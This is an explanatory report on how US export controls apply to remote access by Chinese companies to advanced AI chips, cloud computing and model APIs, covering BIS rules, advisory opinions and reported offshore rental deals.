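# Restricting foreign adversaries' remote access to US cloud compute and AI model APIs

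## How export controls apply to chips, clouds and models

US export controls are rules on which goods, software and technical knowledge may leave the United States, and on who may receive them abroad. Since October 2022 they have restricted the sale to China of the advanced chips that developers use to train and run artificial intelligence. But a company in Shanghai can rent a server in Malaysia or Virginia and run its own programs on it over the internet, or pay an American company for answers from an AI model, without any hardware crossing a border. Lawyers and officials use the term "remote access" for using a chip, program or model over a network while it stays where it is.

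For years US law did not restrict most remote access, partly because the government had issued opinions that cloud computing is not an export. Serious attempts to change this began in January 2024 with a proposal to make cloud providers identify their foreign customers. They have since led to a bill in Congress and a November 2026 rule on overseas data centers. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026), which issued the rule, presented it as a way to stop companies from using computing in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

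### The agency, the statute and the regulations

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. Its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), passed in August 2018 as part of that year's defense authorization act. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) summarizes those powers. ECRA lets the agency regulate exports from the United States, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers between parties inside one foreign country. To do this, BIS may keep a list of controlled items, require licenses and take other necessary action that no other law forbids. Exports, reexports and transfers all involve an item changing place or changing hands, and much of the legal argument about cloud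 computing depends on that fact.

ECRA also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a proposal and wait for comments before a rule takes effect. BIS often uses this exemption to issue "interim final rules", which take effect immediately or within weeks and are open to public comment after they are issued.

The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) give each listed item a code, called an Export Control Classification Number. Advanced AI chips fall under 3A090 and the computers that contain them under 4A090. A company that wants to ship such a chip looks up its code, then checks the destination, the recipient and the intended use. If any of these triggers a license requirement, the company must get a license from BIS before shipping, unless an exception in the regulations applies. Under the "foreign direct product" rules, the EAR also cover some items made abroad with US technology or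 equipment. These rules are especially important for chips designed in California and manufactured in Taiwan.

An exporter can still ship an item that requires a license if BIS approves the application. How strict the requirement is depends on BIS's review policy, which can be a presumption of approval, a presumption of denial, or case-by-case review. In January 2026, for example, BIS kept the license requirement for China but moved some chips, including Nvidia's H200, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

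Export controls can depend on an item's destination, recipient or end use. Suppose a dealer sells a rack of restricted AI chips to a data center in Norway. The chip controls do not treat Norway as a restricted destination, so the location alone does not trigger them. If the buyer is the Norwegian subsidiary of a Chinese company, a control on recipients applies. (The best-known control on recipients is the Entity List, on which BIS names particular foreign parties.) If the buyer is Norwegian-owned but plans to rent the whole rack to a company in Beijing, only an end-use control, a license requirement that depends on what the item will be used for, can cover this sale. BIS wrote a general end-use control for such sales only in November 2026. End-use controls are weaker because they usually depend on what the seller knows. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*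 (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, the November 2026 control applies when the party moving the chips has "knowledge" of the prohibited use at the time of the transaction.

### The chip controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS released the first controls on advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022. A year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), it again argued that advanced chips and supercomputers are critical to developing weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems, and that AI models trained on such chips can improve the design and use of all of these. BIS added that China wants these models so that it can surpass the military capabilities of the United States and its allies. These reasons concern what the computing makes possible, but the controls applied to chips, which existing law already provided a way to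 control.

Companies complained that they had no time to prepare. BIS replied that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China six months to stockpile. Other commenters warned that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American sellers. BIS said it shared the concern about controls that only one country imposes and had tried to narrow the rules where it could.

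The October 2023 rule, which took effect on November 17 of that year, changed the technical criteria for which chips are controlled and extended the license requirement to shipments to most countries in three EAR country groups. The most important group here is Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo, which include China. BIS would presume denial of license applications for D:5 countries and Macau, and would generally presume approval for the other newly covered countries.

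The part of the 2023 rule that bears most on remote access was an exception to that leniency. BIS also required a license if the recipient or its ultimate parent company was headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, wherever the recipient itself was located. A Chinese cloud company therefore needed a license to have restricted chips shipped to a subsidiary in a third country. The rule did not cover remote use of the chips, however, so a data center operator with no Chinese owner could still buy them and take Chinese customers.

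In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS described as a framework for regulating the global spread of the most advanced models and large clusters of chips. For the most capable chips, the rule folded the headquarters test into a new worldwide license requirement. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, and some exporters began to wonder whether the headquarters test still applied. BIS confirmed on May 31, 2026, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), that the test dated from 2023 and still applied. BIS also said in the guidance that "bona fide" data center operators did not have to stop using or servicing chips they already had. In *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, Rosenbaum and Levitt (2026)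 pointed out that BIS did not define who counts as bona fide. They advised sellers to investigate the corporate structure of every customer, since a local buyer may have a parent in China.

In January 2026, BIS opened case-by-case review to exports of H200-class chips from the United States to users in China and Macau, but kept the presumption of denial for a Chinese company's data center outside China. This made the headquarters test look odder, because a Chinese firm had a better formal chance of a license for a chip in Shenzhen than for the same chip in a third country. The new policy's conditions include a cap on shipments to China and Macau at half of what the seller had shipped to US customers. Two other conditions concern remote access. The buyer must run "know your customer" checks, verifying who its own customers are, to keep unauthorized parties from using the chips over a network.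 The applicant must also list the remote users who are located in, or have an ultimate parent in, any of eight named places.

### Total processing performance

Whether a chip needs a license depends mainly on a number called total processing performance (TPP). The definition in the 2023 rule is:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds the product to a running total, and neural networks consist mostly of this step repeated. The formula multiplies by 2 because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. The bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Chips handle short, imprecise numbers faster than long ones, and multiplying by the length stops a chipmaker's choice of format from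 distorting the comparison. If a chip supports several formats, the highest result counts, and the scores of multiple processing units are added together.

Nvidia's H100, a workhorse of AI training since 2022, makes a good example. For the SXM version of the chip, NVIDIA advertises 1,979 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. The catch is in a footnote to the datasheet, where NVIDIA explains that this figure assumes "sparsity", a technique that skips over zeros, and that the figure without it is half as large. The BIS definition counts only the calculation without the shortcut, so the usable number is 989.5. It already counts two operations per multiply-accumulate, which means the factor of 2 is built in:

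989.5 × 16 = 15,832 TPP

The 8-bit score is the same, because halving the bit length doubles the speed (1,979 × 8 = 15,832). The score for 64-bit numbers, which scientific simulations need, is only 67 × 64 = 4,288, but only the highest score counts.

The H100's TPP is more than three times the main threshold of 4,800. Its predecessor, the A100, is just over the threshold. NVIDIA lists it at 312 trillion 16-bit operations per second without sparsity, which, multiplied by 16 bits, gives a TPP of 4,992. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 can also fall under the controls if it has enough performance per square millimeter of silicon. Without a rule like this, a maker could sell several small chips that together did the work of one large one.

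TPP measures only how fast a chip does arithmetic. It does not measure how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, which often limits speed when a model is answering questions, so the January 2026 policy set a limit on memory bandwidth alongside its TPP limit of 21,000. TPP is convenient because it can be summed across chips. Ten H100s have a combined TPP of 158,320, and the November 2026 rule uses a combined TPP of 12 million as its threshold for a data center's service to Chinese customers.

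### Renting chips, querying a model, holding the weights

Someone abroad can use American AI technology without buying a chip in three main ways, and they give the user very different powers.

Infrastructure as a service (IaaS) is the rental of raw computing power. The customer rents processors for an hour or a year and installs its own software and data. It can train a new model, adapt an existing one, or run a service for its own users, and it can download what it has made when the lease ends. For a developer training a model, this comes close to owning the chips. The provider knows who pays the bill and how much computing the account uses, but may know little about the work itself. NVIDIA even markets the H100 partly on a security feature that isolates a customer's workload from the rest of the machine.

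A model API (application programming interface) gives the customer much less access. The customer sends a prompt, and the provider runs the model on its own hardware and returns a reply. The customer never gets a copy of the model and cannot examine its internals. The provider can record the traffic, refuse a request or close the account. But it cannot control replies it has already sent, and a customer that collects enough of them can use them to train its own model, a practice developers call distillation.

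A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, often hundreds of billions of them, stored as files. Whoever has a copy can run the model on any adequate hardware, retrain it for other purposes and strip out its safeguards, and the developer cannot take the copy back. Some companies publish their weights. When they do not, sending the files abroad looks much more like a traditional export than answering a prompt does, because the model itself is transferred. BIS created a classification for certain model weights in the AI Diffusion Rule, but it never became a working control. The agency declined to enforce the rule from May 2025 and, according to Morrison Foerster, removed the classification in November 2026.

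In practice, chips, clouds and models overlap. A company can download published model weights and run them on rented chips, or collect a model's responses through an API and use them to train another model on a rented cluster.

The effect of a limit on computing depends on what the user wants to do, because training a model takes vastly more arithmetic than using it once. Models read and write text in tokens, which are short pieces of words. A common rule of thumb is that, to process one token, a standard model performs roughly one multiplication and one addition for each of its N parameters (the weights), or 2N operations. Training also requires calculating how to adjust every parameter, which takes about 4N more operations, for a total of 6N per token. Training on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D operations.

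Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens of text takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. At the full rated 16-bit speed, a single H100 would need 200 years and 10,000 of them about a week, though real clusters run well below the rated speed. Writing a 1,000-token answer with the trained model takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ operations, which one H100 at its rated speed would complete in about a seventh of a second. Training the model therefore takes 45 billion times as many operations as writing one such answer.

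That ratio is for one answer, but a popular model gives billions. By the same formulas, running a model takes more total computation than training it once the model has processed over three times as many tokens as it was trained on. Developers therefore need many chips for both training and running models. A company that cannot assemble a large cluster has trouble training a frontier model. If it already has the weights of one, a shortage of chips limits how many people it can serve.

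### Who counts as an adversary

The term "foreign adversary" has several legal definitions, and who a measure covers depends on which one it uses.

The chip rules don't use the word "adversary". They use Country Group D:5 plus Macau, with Hong Kong counted as part of China, and apply the headquarters test to companies from those places. D:5 lists countries under an arms embargo, so it also includes countries with no part in the competition over AI, such as Myanmar.

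"Foreign adversary" is defined in a separate set of Commerce Department regulations, which cover the security of the supply chain for information and communications technology. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Determination of foreign adversaries* listed China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and "Venezuelan politician Nicolás Maduro". The Secretary of Commerce can change the list without prior notice, and it applies only to the executive order behind those regulations and the rules made under that order. The Justice Department uses a nearly identical list of "countries of concern" to restrict sales of Americans' personal data, but the eCFR's *Determination of Countries of Concern* names Venezuela itself instead of Maduro. The January 2026 license conditions use a third list, of eight places: Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela.

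Bills in Congress have added the term "foreign person of concern", which describes a person or company rather than a country and has no legal force until a bill that defines it becomes law. A company headquartered in Beijing would be an obvious target under any of these terms, but measures can differ on whether they cover its subsidiary in Singapore, a Belarusian customer, or a Chinese citizen who works for a European firm.

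## Why renting a controlled chip was not an export

Cloud computing stayed outside US export controls largely because of an advisory opinion that BIS issued in January 2009, years before it restricted AI chips. An advisory opinion is a letter in which the agency explains how it interprets its regulations on a particular set of facts. This one answered a request to explain how the EAR applied to "grid" and "cloud" services, which were then fairly new. BIS (2009) concluded that providing computing capacity was a service that the EAR did not cover, because the provider was "not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user."

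### The advisory opinions, 2009 to 2014

The EAR regulate items and their movements. A cloud provider keeps its machines, and the customer sends in data and gets results back, so no controlled item passes between them. BIS did consider a provider an exporter if it sent the customer software that was needed to use the service and not publicly available, or if it supplied unpublished manuals or technical advice on how to use the system.

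It was less clear who the exporter was when a foreign customer designed something on an American server and downloaded it. BIS reasoned that the provider was normally not the exporter, because the customer gets the main benefit of the download. But the regulations define an exporter as a person in the United States, so a customer abroad could not be the exporter either. On this reading, it is hard to identify anyone with an exporter's duties. BIS added that a provider did not have to ask about its customers' nationality, because the service was not subject to the EAR.

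These answers applied to the facts described in the request, where customers stored data or ran "pre-determined programs" and the provider could not see which application a customer ran. BIS warned at the end of the letter that different facts might create different obligations.

A second opinion, in January 2011, dealt with cloud companies' own staff. Under the EAR, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States counts as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. A cloud company might therefore have needed licenses for foreign IT staff who could see customers' controlled data. BIS decided that the company did not need them because it was not the exporter of that data, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) recounts. Lawyers had doubts at the time. Nixon Peabody (2011)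 pointed out that the two opinions covered few scenarios and left the burden of compliance on the user. Export Law Blog's *Once More Unto the Breach* (2011) called the logic "a bit at odds" with the usual understanding of an export.

The most important opinion for hosted software is BIS's *Advisory Opinion on Cloud-based Storefronts* (November 2014), which covers programs that customers use on the seller's server instead of downloading. Some of the programs in question were encryption software that many foreign governments could not receive without a license. BIS said those governments could use the software online, because the user sends data to the server and gets processed data back. It concluded that no software is exported, so there is no basis for requiring a license. BIS allowed that some technology might be exported in the process, but not the program itself.

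BIS then applied the same reasoning to servers abroad. A company could export the encryption software to a private firm in most countries so that the firm could set up a storefront there. If foreign governments then used the software through that storefront, no reexport took place. The later trouble with chips came from a very similar arrangement, in which a company lawfully shipped chips to a private operator in a third country and a customer who could not have received them directly then used them remotely.

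This was good news for software companies. In December, the lawyer DeButts (2014) said the opinion completed the guidance on how they could lawfully serve customers abroad. But Export Law Blog's *Some Clouds Do Have Silver Linings (or Not)* identified the weak point, which is that a foreigner who uses Photoshop on an American server is using it exactly as if it were on a local hard drive.

A sensible reply for software is that someone with a copy of a program can take it apart, pass it on and keep it for good, while an online user loses access when the provider closes the account. Export controls have traditionally tried to prevent the loss of control that comes with handing over a copy. A rule that BIS adopted in June 2016 for controlled technology and source code makes the same distinction. According to Latham & Watkins, a company can store such material on foreign servers without exporting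 it if the material is unclassified, the company encrypts it end to end to a set standard, and it does not intentionally store it in a D:5 country. The export happens when the company gives a foreign person the means to read the material, such as a password or decryption key, because reading it is enough to acquire the information.

Using a chip remotely does not give the user its design, so on this logic no technology has leaked. But BIS meant the chip controls to limit access to computing power, and renting the chips provides that access.

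### One server in three places

Suppose a company headquartered in Shanghai wants to train a model on a server with eight H100 chips. It could buy the server, rent one in Malaysia or rent one in Virginia.

If a company based in Shanghai buys an H100 server and has it shipped there, the seller needs a license. The H100 is within the limits for the case-by-case review that BIS opened in January 2026, so approval is more likely than it was under the earlier presumption of denial. Shipping the server to the company's subsidiary in Kuala Lumpur would still require a license, because the subsidiary's ultimate parent is in Shanghai.

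Now suppose a Malaysian-owned data center buys the server and rents it to the Shanghai company. Before November 2026, the seller could normally ship it to Malaysia without a license. The AI Diffusion Rule had created a worldwide license requirement, but BIS never enforced it against sales like this one. Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) explains that the non-enforcement policy applied to controls on destinations, as long as no company from a D:5 country or Macau was involved in the transaction. The server remained subject to the EAR after it arrived, so the Malaysian owner could not ship it to Shanghai without a license.

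It could still rent the eight chips to the Shanghai company, which could train its model on them and download the result. US export controls previously did not bar data centers from providing remote access to places where shipping the same hardware would require a license, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The case was even simpler in Virginia. An American data center buys the server from an American dealer, the server stays in the country, and the Shanghai company logs in over the internet. BIS addressed this situation in 2009, and the provider did not have to ask where the customer came from. It had to consider export controls only if it sent the customer controlled software or technical information, or if it knew of one of the prohibited uses described below. The customer could then download the finished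 model from the United States, since no working control on model weights prevented it.

The restriction on purchases still matters, because a company that buys a server can keep it for years, use it in secret or sell it, while the owner of a leased server can end the lease.

### What was already illegal or risky

The EAR also restrict what Americans may do for certain foreign weapons programs, even when no item moves. BIS told cloud providers in the 2009 letter that this rule applied to them. A provider needed a license if it knew its service would "directly assist" work on missiles in certain countries or on chemical or biological weapons anywhere.

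The rule has since become broader. As of August 2026, the eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of "U.S. persons"* required a "U.S. person" to have a license to "support" nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work in the places covered, or military intelligence in China and several other countries. Support includes any contract or service that the person knows "may assist or benefit" such a use, so the help does not have to be direct. BIS presumes that it will deny license applications to support military intelligence. An American cloud company that knowingly rented chips to a Chinese military intelligence agency without a license would therefore have broken the law, whether the chips were in Virginia or Malaysia.

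However, this rule has large gaps. It does not cover an ordinary military customer with no connection to intelligence or the listed weapons. BIS's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024) proposed extending it to military and intelligence users more generally, but the regulation still lacked that extension two years later. The rule also binds only US persons. It could apply to an American engineer at a Malaysian data center, but not to the Malaysian company that owns the data center.

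Sanctions are a separate risk. The Treasury Department's Office of Foreign Assets Control can prohibit services to particular people and places, and BIS reminded cloud providers in 2009 that they might need a Treasury license even where the EAR required none. Sanctions matter a great deal for a customer in Iran but less for most Chinese AI companies, because China is not under a comprehensive US embargo and the Treasury's restrictions there depend on who the customer is. The Entity List had the same gap as the chip controls, because it restricts sending items to the companies on it, and a rented chip stays with the cloud provider.

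On May 13, 2025, BIS tried to get more out of the existing rules. In BIS's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), the agency declared that access to advanced chips for training AI models could enable military intelligence and weapons of mass destruction in D:5 countries and Macau. It then listed activities that might need a license when a party knows that a model will serve such a purpose:

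- exporting chips to a cloud provider, knowing that the provider will use them to train models for a company from one of those places
- transferring chips that a cloud provider already has, knowing that they will go to the same use
- providing a service, as a US person, that may assist the training

BIS also threatened to put foreign companies that supported such training on the Entity List, even if they had broken no rule.

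The statement can be read broadly or narrowly. The listed activities mention only training for companies from D:5 countries or Macau, which would cover nearly every Chinese AI developer. But the sentence introducing the list requires knowledge that the model will be used for weapons or military intelligence, which would exclude a shopping assistant or a translation model. The narrow reading fits the regulations better, because the controls BIS was interpreting concern those uses and not AI in general. The statement was also mainly about training, not about Chinese companies renting chips to run finished models for their users.

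Still, the BIS statement made it harder for exporters to plead ignorance. "Knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability, and Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement* connects this definition to foreign data centers with Chinese clients. BIS also warned exporters not to "self-blind" by avoiding information that would trigger a license requirement. The statement was not a regulation, but WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on "AI Diffusion" Officially Paused* (2025) argued that it could give exporters the knowledge that triggers a license requirement. A California dealer with good reason to think that a Malaysian buyer's main client was a Chinese weapons laboratory could no longer claim that it had never thought about the connection.

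None of this was a general ban on renting to Chinese companies. Baker McKenzie (2026), describing the law that January, wrote that BIS had "not broadly regulated mere remote access". A data center had to do some investigation of an ordinary commercial customer from China, but could usually rent to it.

### The guidance of May 2026

A year later, BIS faced a dispute over whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia to buy advanced processors, including Nvidia's Blackwell chips, without the required licenses (Quartz, 2026). BIS then issued guidance on May 31, 2026, confirming that the headquarters test still applied to such sales.

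The guidance based its license requirement on who received the chips and who ultimately owned that recipient, not on who used the chips remotely. Suppose a Malaysian subsidiary of a Shanghai company owns one data center, and a Malaysian businessman owns an identical one and rents all of it to the same Shanghai company. The Shanghai company would use the chips in both. Under the guidance, a dealer needed a license to sell restricted chips to the first data center. BIS did not mention tenants, so the guidance added no license requirement for sales to the second.

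The promise to "bona fide" data center operators can be explained the same way. The EAR forbid parties to proceed with a transaction when they know a violation has occurred. If a data center had received chips without a required license, even a repair might have put the operator or its contractors at risk. The promise eased that worry, until further notice, for operators who were otherwise following the EAR. BIS did not say that past sales without a license were lawful, and it pointed readers to the procedure for reporting their own violations. The law firm Greenberg Traurig took this as a possible sign of more enforcement to come (*'Enforcement Pause' Has Limits*, 2026).

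So the guidance let some operators keep using hardware, but it did not give them a new permission to rent it out. A data center with no Chinese owner had not needed permission to rent out its hardware.

### Did BIS need Congress?

Senator Dave McCormick, a sponsor of the bill to add remote access to ECRA, said in a statement quoted by Latham & Watkins that foreign developers could train models on advanced chips under US jurisdiction and that BIS "has no authority to require a license". The text of ECRA partly supports him. It covers exports, reexports and in-country transfers, along with the activities of US persons in connection with particular weapons and foreign security services, but it does not mention using an item remotely.

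The advisory opinions were a weaker obstacle than the statute because they were letters about particular facts, and BIS could have replaced them. BIS could reasonably have distinguished a provider in 2009, which might not have been able to tell which machine a customer was using, from a company that leases a customer thousands of identified AI chips for a year. But if using a machine remotely counted as exporting the machine, using a program remotely would look like exporting the program, and every American company with hosted software and foreign customers would have had to check for license requirements. BIS could have written exceptions, but it would have been rebuilding a large part of its system on a new meaning of "export".

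A narrower argument is that the rental is an in-country transfer, which BIS defines as a change in an item's end use or end user. When the Malaysian data center rents its server to the Shanghai company, the end user arguably changes even though the server does not move. BIS hinted at this reading in its 2025 policy statement when it discussed chips that cloud providers already had. But the reading is hard to reconcile with the 2014 opinion, in which BIS found no reexport when foreign governments used software that a private firm hosted abroad. It also would not cover rentals of servers in Virginia, since an in-country transfer takes place within a foreign country.

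The rule on US persons offered a more promising route, because it covers services directly. BIS can inform Americans that they need a license for an activity that "could involve" support for weapons or military intelligence. It has already used this power against China's chip industry. Under the eCFR text, Americans need a license to ship or service certain items for advanced-chip factories in China owned by companies with a Chinese headquarters or ultimate parent. BIS does not have to show that any particular chip will end up in a weapon. It could have tried the same approach with cloud companies by declaring that training large models for Chinese developers could involve support for weapons or military intelligence.

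That would have covered American providers in Virginia and many of their overseas operations, but not foreign-owned data centers. A provider could also have objected that a commercial chatbot has too little to do with weapons to fall under the statute. The objection is serious, although BIS had already accepted a fairly loose connection to weapons when it restricted work on chip factories.

BIS could also regulate remote access by attaching conditions to the shipment of a chip, without claiming that remote access was itself an export. In the 2009 letter, BIS discussed a license exception for computers that already barred nationals of Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Sudan and Syria from using the machines "computationally" as well as physically. BIS said the condition still applied to computers shipped under that exception, even if their owner used them to provide a service outside the EAR. It stopped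 applying only where a cloud system made it impossible to tell which machine a user was on. The January 2026 licenses for China use the same technique by requiring buyers to check their remote customers.

BIS eventually chose this route for overseas data centers. Its *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) called the new end-use control a "logical extension of existing controls". Wiley concluded that the rule substantially narrowed the old position on cloud computing but did not entirely overturn it. The rule's treatment of earlier rentals is more doubtful. According to Morrison Foerster, it includes "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of past data center projects with Chinese remote users. A company that relied on the advisory opinions would have a good argument against any claim that ordinary commercial rental had always been illegal.

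McCormick's statement was therefore too broad. BIS had the authority to restrict chip sales to a Malaysian data center based on how the data center would use the chips. His argument is much stronger for the server in Virginia. No one exports that server, so BIS has no shipment to attach a condition to. To require a license for an ordinary commercial lease there, BIS would have to stretch the rule on US persons or get new authority from Congress.

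## How Chinese companies have rented American computing power

Before November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent advanced chips abroad legally, and by 2025 some of the largest were training their main models that way. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing two people with direct knowledge, that Alibaba and ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, were training their latest language models in data centers across Southeast Asia. According to OODA Loop's *China's tech giants take AI model training offshore to tap Nvidia chips*, offshore training had grown steadily since April, when the Trump administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia made only for China. The data centers had foreign owners, and TechSpot names Singapore and Malaysia among the host countries. *O país improvável que virou um polo da corrida global da IA* (Satariano and Wu, 2026) describes American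 and Chinese technology giants investing billions of dollars in huge Malaysian data centers, which put pressure on local resources.

### How a rental works

Alibaba's deal with Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out Nvidia chips, is unusually well documented. Megaspeed is under criminal investigation for reasons described below, but the contract followed a common pattern.

Chinese companies usually rent American computing power through subsidiaries outside China. Alibaba used Apex Enterprise Solutions, a Singapore company founded in July 2023. Apex signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, according to corporate records obtained by Bloomberg and described in *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

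The customer then pays a deposit. Megaspeed is a "neocloud", a newer kind of cloud company specializing in AI chips, and neoclouds often wait for a guaranteed customer before buying any. On June 18, 2024, Apex paid Megaspeed an advance of up to nearly $474 million, and Megaspeed offered shares in its Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix, as collateral. Megaspeed began importing Nvidia chips within a week, according to customs records.

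The operator installs the servers, often in a building someone else owns. Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data center in Johor, Malaysia, owned by the Malaysian company YTL, according to New York Times reporting cited in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). After installation, the operator keeps the servers running, and the customer's engineers log in over the internet to train models or serve users.

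Alibaba did the computing on Speedmatrix's chips in YTL's building, under a contract held by Apex. Under the headquarters test, a seller would have needed a license to ship the chips to Apex, but Apex received only a service.

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) found that Chinese customers had reserved much of Southeast Asia's new computing capacity under contracts of five to seven years. By the time those contracts end, the chips will probably be far behind the best available. But a lease also lets a company move to newer hardware. When Nvidia presented its Rubin systems in January 2026, it named American customers and no Chinese ones. Chinese developers then began negotiating to rent Rubin systems in Southeast Asia and the Middle East, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI developers explore renting Nvidia's Rubin GPU in the cloud*.

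### Who provides the computing

American cloud companies own most of the world's supply of AI computing power. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, 2026) attributes about 16 million of the 20 million "H100-equivalents" sold since 2022 to the main American cloud providers. (An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one H100 chip, usually calculated from a chip's peak speed on 8-bit numbers.) In the best-known case of an American company serving a Chinese developer, Oracle operates a cluster in Johor for ByteDance. Other American companies may also have many Chinese customers, but they do not publish the figures. Carnegie puts their investment in AI infrastructure in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand at more than $21 billion.

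The independent operators are smaller, and some depend heavily on one Chinese customer. Nscale, a British neocloud, rents more than 2,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips in Norway to Spring, a ByteDance subsidiary in Singapore. Spring supplied 73% of Nscale's revenue in 2025. According to *China's ByteDance gained access to over 2,000 Nvidia B200 chips* (Morales, 2026), Nscale did not name ByteDance in its filings for a US stock market listing, and a supporting document described Spring only as a significant customer. A search of those filings only for well-known Chinese names would have missed the connection.

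Other data centers are built for a single Chinese tenant. ByteDance has a project at the port of Pecém in northeastern Brazil and is looking for developers for a possible second phase, according to TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly weighs expanding its Brazil data center project* (2026). The seller of the chips for such a site needed a license if ByteDance took delivery, but normally not if a Brazilian developer did. The categories overlap, since Oracle's Johor cluster has an American operator but exists largely for one Chinese customer.

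### The known deals

Chinese companies have disclosed little about their leases, so most of the figures come from journalists. According to AIAIAI.FYI's *Nscale has about $3B in compute leasing deals with Chinese firms* (2026), the Financial Times reported on December 1, 2026, that Nscale had about $3 billion in leasing deals with Chinese customers, including Tencent, the owner of WeChat. The deals were at different stages, according to EconoTimes' *Nscale Signs About $3 Billion in Compute-Leasing Agreements* (2026), so some of that computing was not yet in use.

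Alibaba may have made the largest payments. A person familiar with its deals told Reuters that Apex had prepaid about $4.2 billion to Megaspeed and other companies for computing in Southeast Asia, according to Radar Digital's *US adds Alibaba unit and Megaspeed to Entity List* (2026). Among the smaller developers, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, had a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia, but dropped it after the November rule, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. (Blackwell is the generation of Nvidia chips that includes the B200, B300 and GB300.)

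| Customer | Deal | Place or provider | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Up to $474 million prepaid, June 2024 | Megaspeed, Singapore and Malaysia | Corporate records, via Stanciuc |
| Alibaba | About $4.2 billion prepaid in total | Several providers, Southeast Asia | One unnamed source, via Radar Digital |
| ByteDance | More than 2,000 B200 chips | Nscale, Norway | Company filings, via Morales |
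| Tencent | 15,000 B200 chips for $1.2 billion, December 2025 | A Japanese cloud company | Carnegie Endowment |
| Tencent | About 6,000 GB300 chips, planned | Nscale, Indonesia | Unnamed sources, via AIAIAI.FYI |
| Moonshot | $150 million, canceled November 2026 | A data center in Indonesia | Press report by The Information |

These are reported deals rather than modeled estimates, but the evidence for them varies, with filings and corporate records the most reliable. The $4.2 billion figure comes from one unnamed person and probably includes the $474 million, so adding the two would probably count that money twice. It is also hard to infer the number of chips from a prepayment.

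Carnegie counted at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that had "sought" restricted American technology through clouds in third countries. This is evidence of interest from the Chinese state, but it doesn't establish that any of these entities got access.

### Rental and smuggling

Renting chips is different from smuggling them, though news stories often present the two as one trade, partly because both give Chinese developers the use of chips they cannot buy. In a lawful rental, the chips stay in a country where the operator is allowed to have them, while smugglers move them to China without the required license, usually by lying about the buyer or the destination. According to Epoch AI, US prosecutors have accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips to a front company that sent the servers on to China, where customers could use them without an overseas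 lease.

The word "rent" can mislead, because the rented servers may be inside China. In November 2026, Bloomberg reported on documents showing a deal by Moonshot to rent 32 servers in China with Nvidia's B300 chips, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell there. If the documents are genuine, someone had probably already broken US export law before Moonshot rented the servers. Moonshot disputes the documents, according to *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026). US officials had said in July that Moonshot both bought Blackwell systems and rented time on foreign clouds to train its models, according to *China's Moonshot AI reportedly used Nvidia Blackwell chips for training Kimi K3* (Ferreira, 2026).

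### The Megaspeed case

Megaspeed is the hardest case to classify because it ran a real rental business and US officials also suspect it of diverting chips.

Megaspeed began in Singapore in September 2015 as 7Road International, an offshoot of a Chinese gaming business. In March 2023 it took its present name, and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Huang Le is the Chinese name of Alice Huang, who was Megaspeed's managing director until November 2023. Ownership then passed to Swiftdata, a new Singapore company with a single Singaporean director, according to *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (Liang, 2026). Megaspeed later said that Alice Huang had not officially left the company until August 2025.

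Megaspeed grew quickly after its creation in 2023. Nvidia approved it within four days, according to *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Free Malaysia Today. Megaspeed's assets rose from $33 million in 2023 to $3 billion in 2024, and its revenue rose from nothing to $294 million, according to company accounts cited in AsiaOne's *What we know about Megaspeed, Singapore-based customer of Nvidia* (2026). Bloomberg used trade records to estimate that Megaspeed's affiliates imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware by November 2025, which made Megaspeed Nvidia's largest customer in Southeast Asia. The $4.6 billion was for hardware and Alibaba's prepayments were for services, so adding them would count some of the same business twice.

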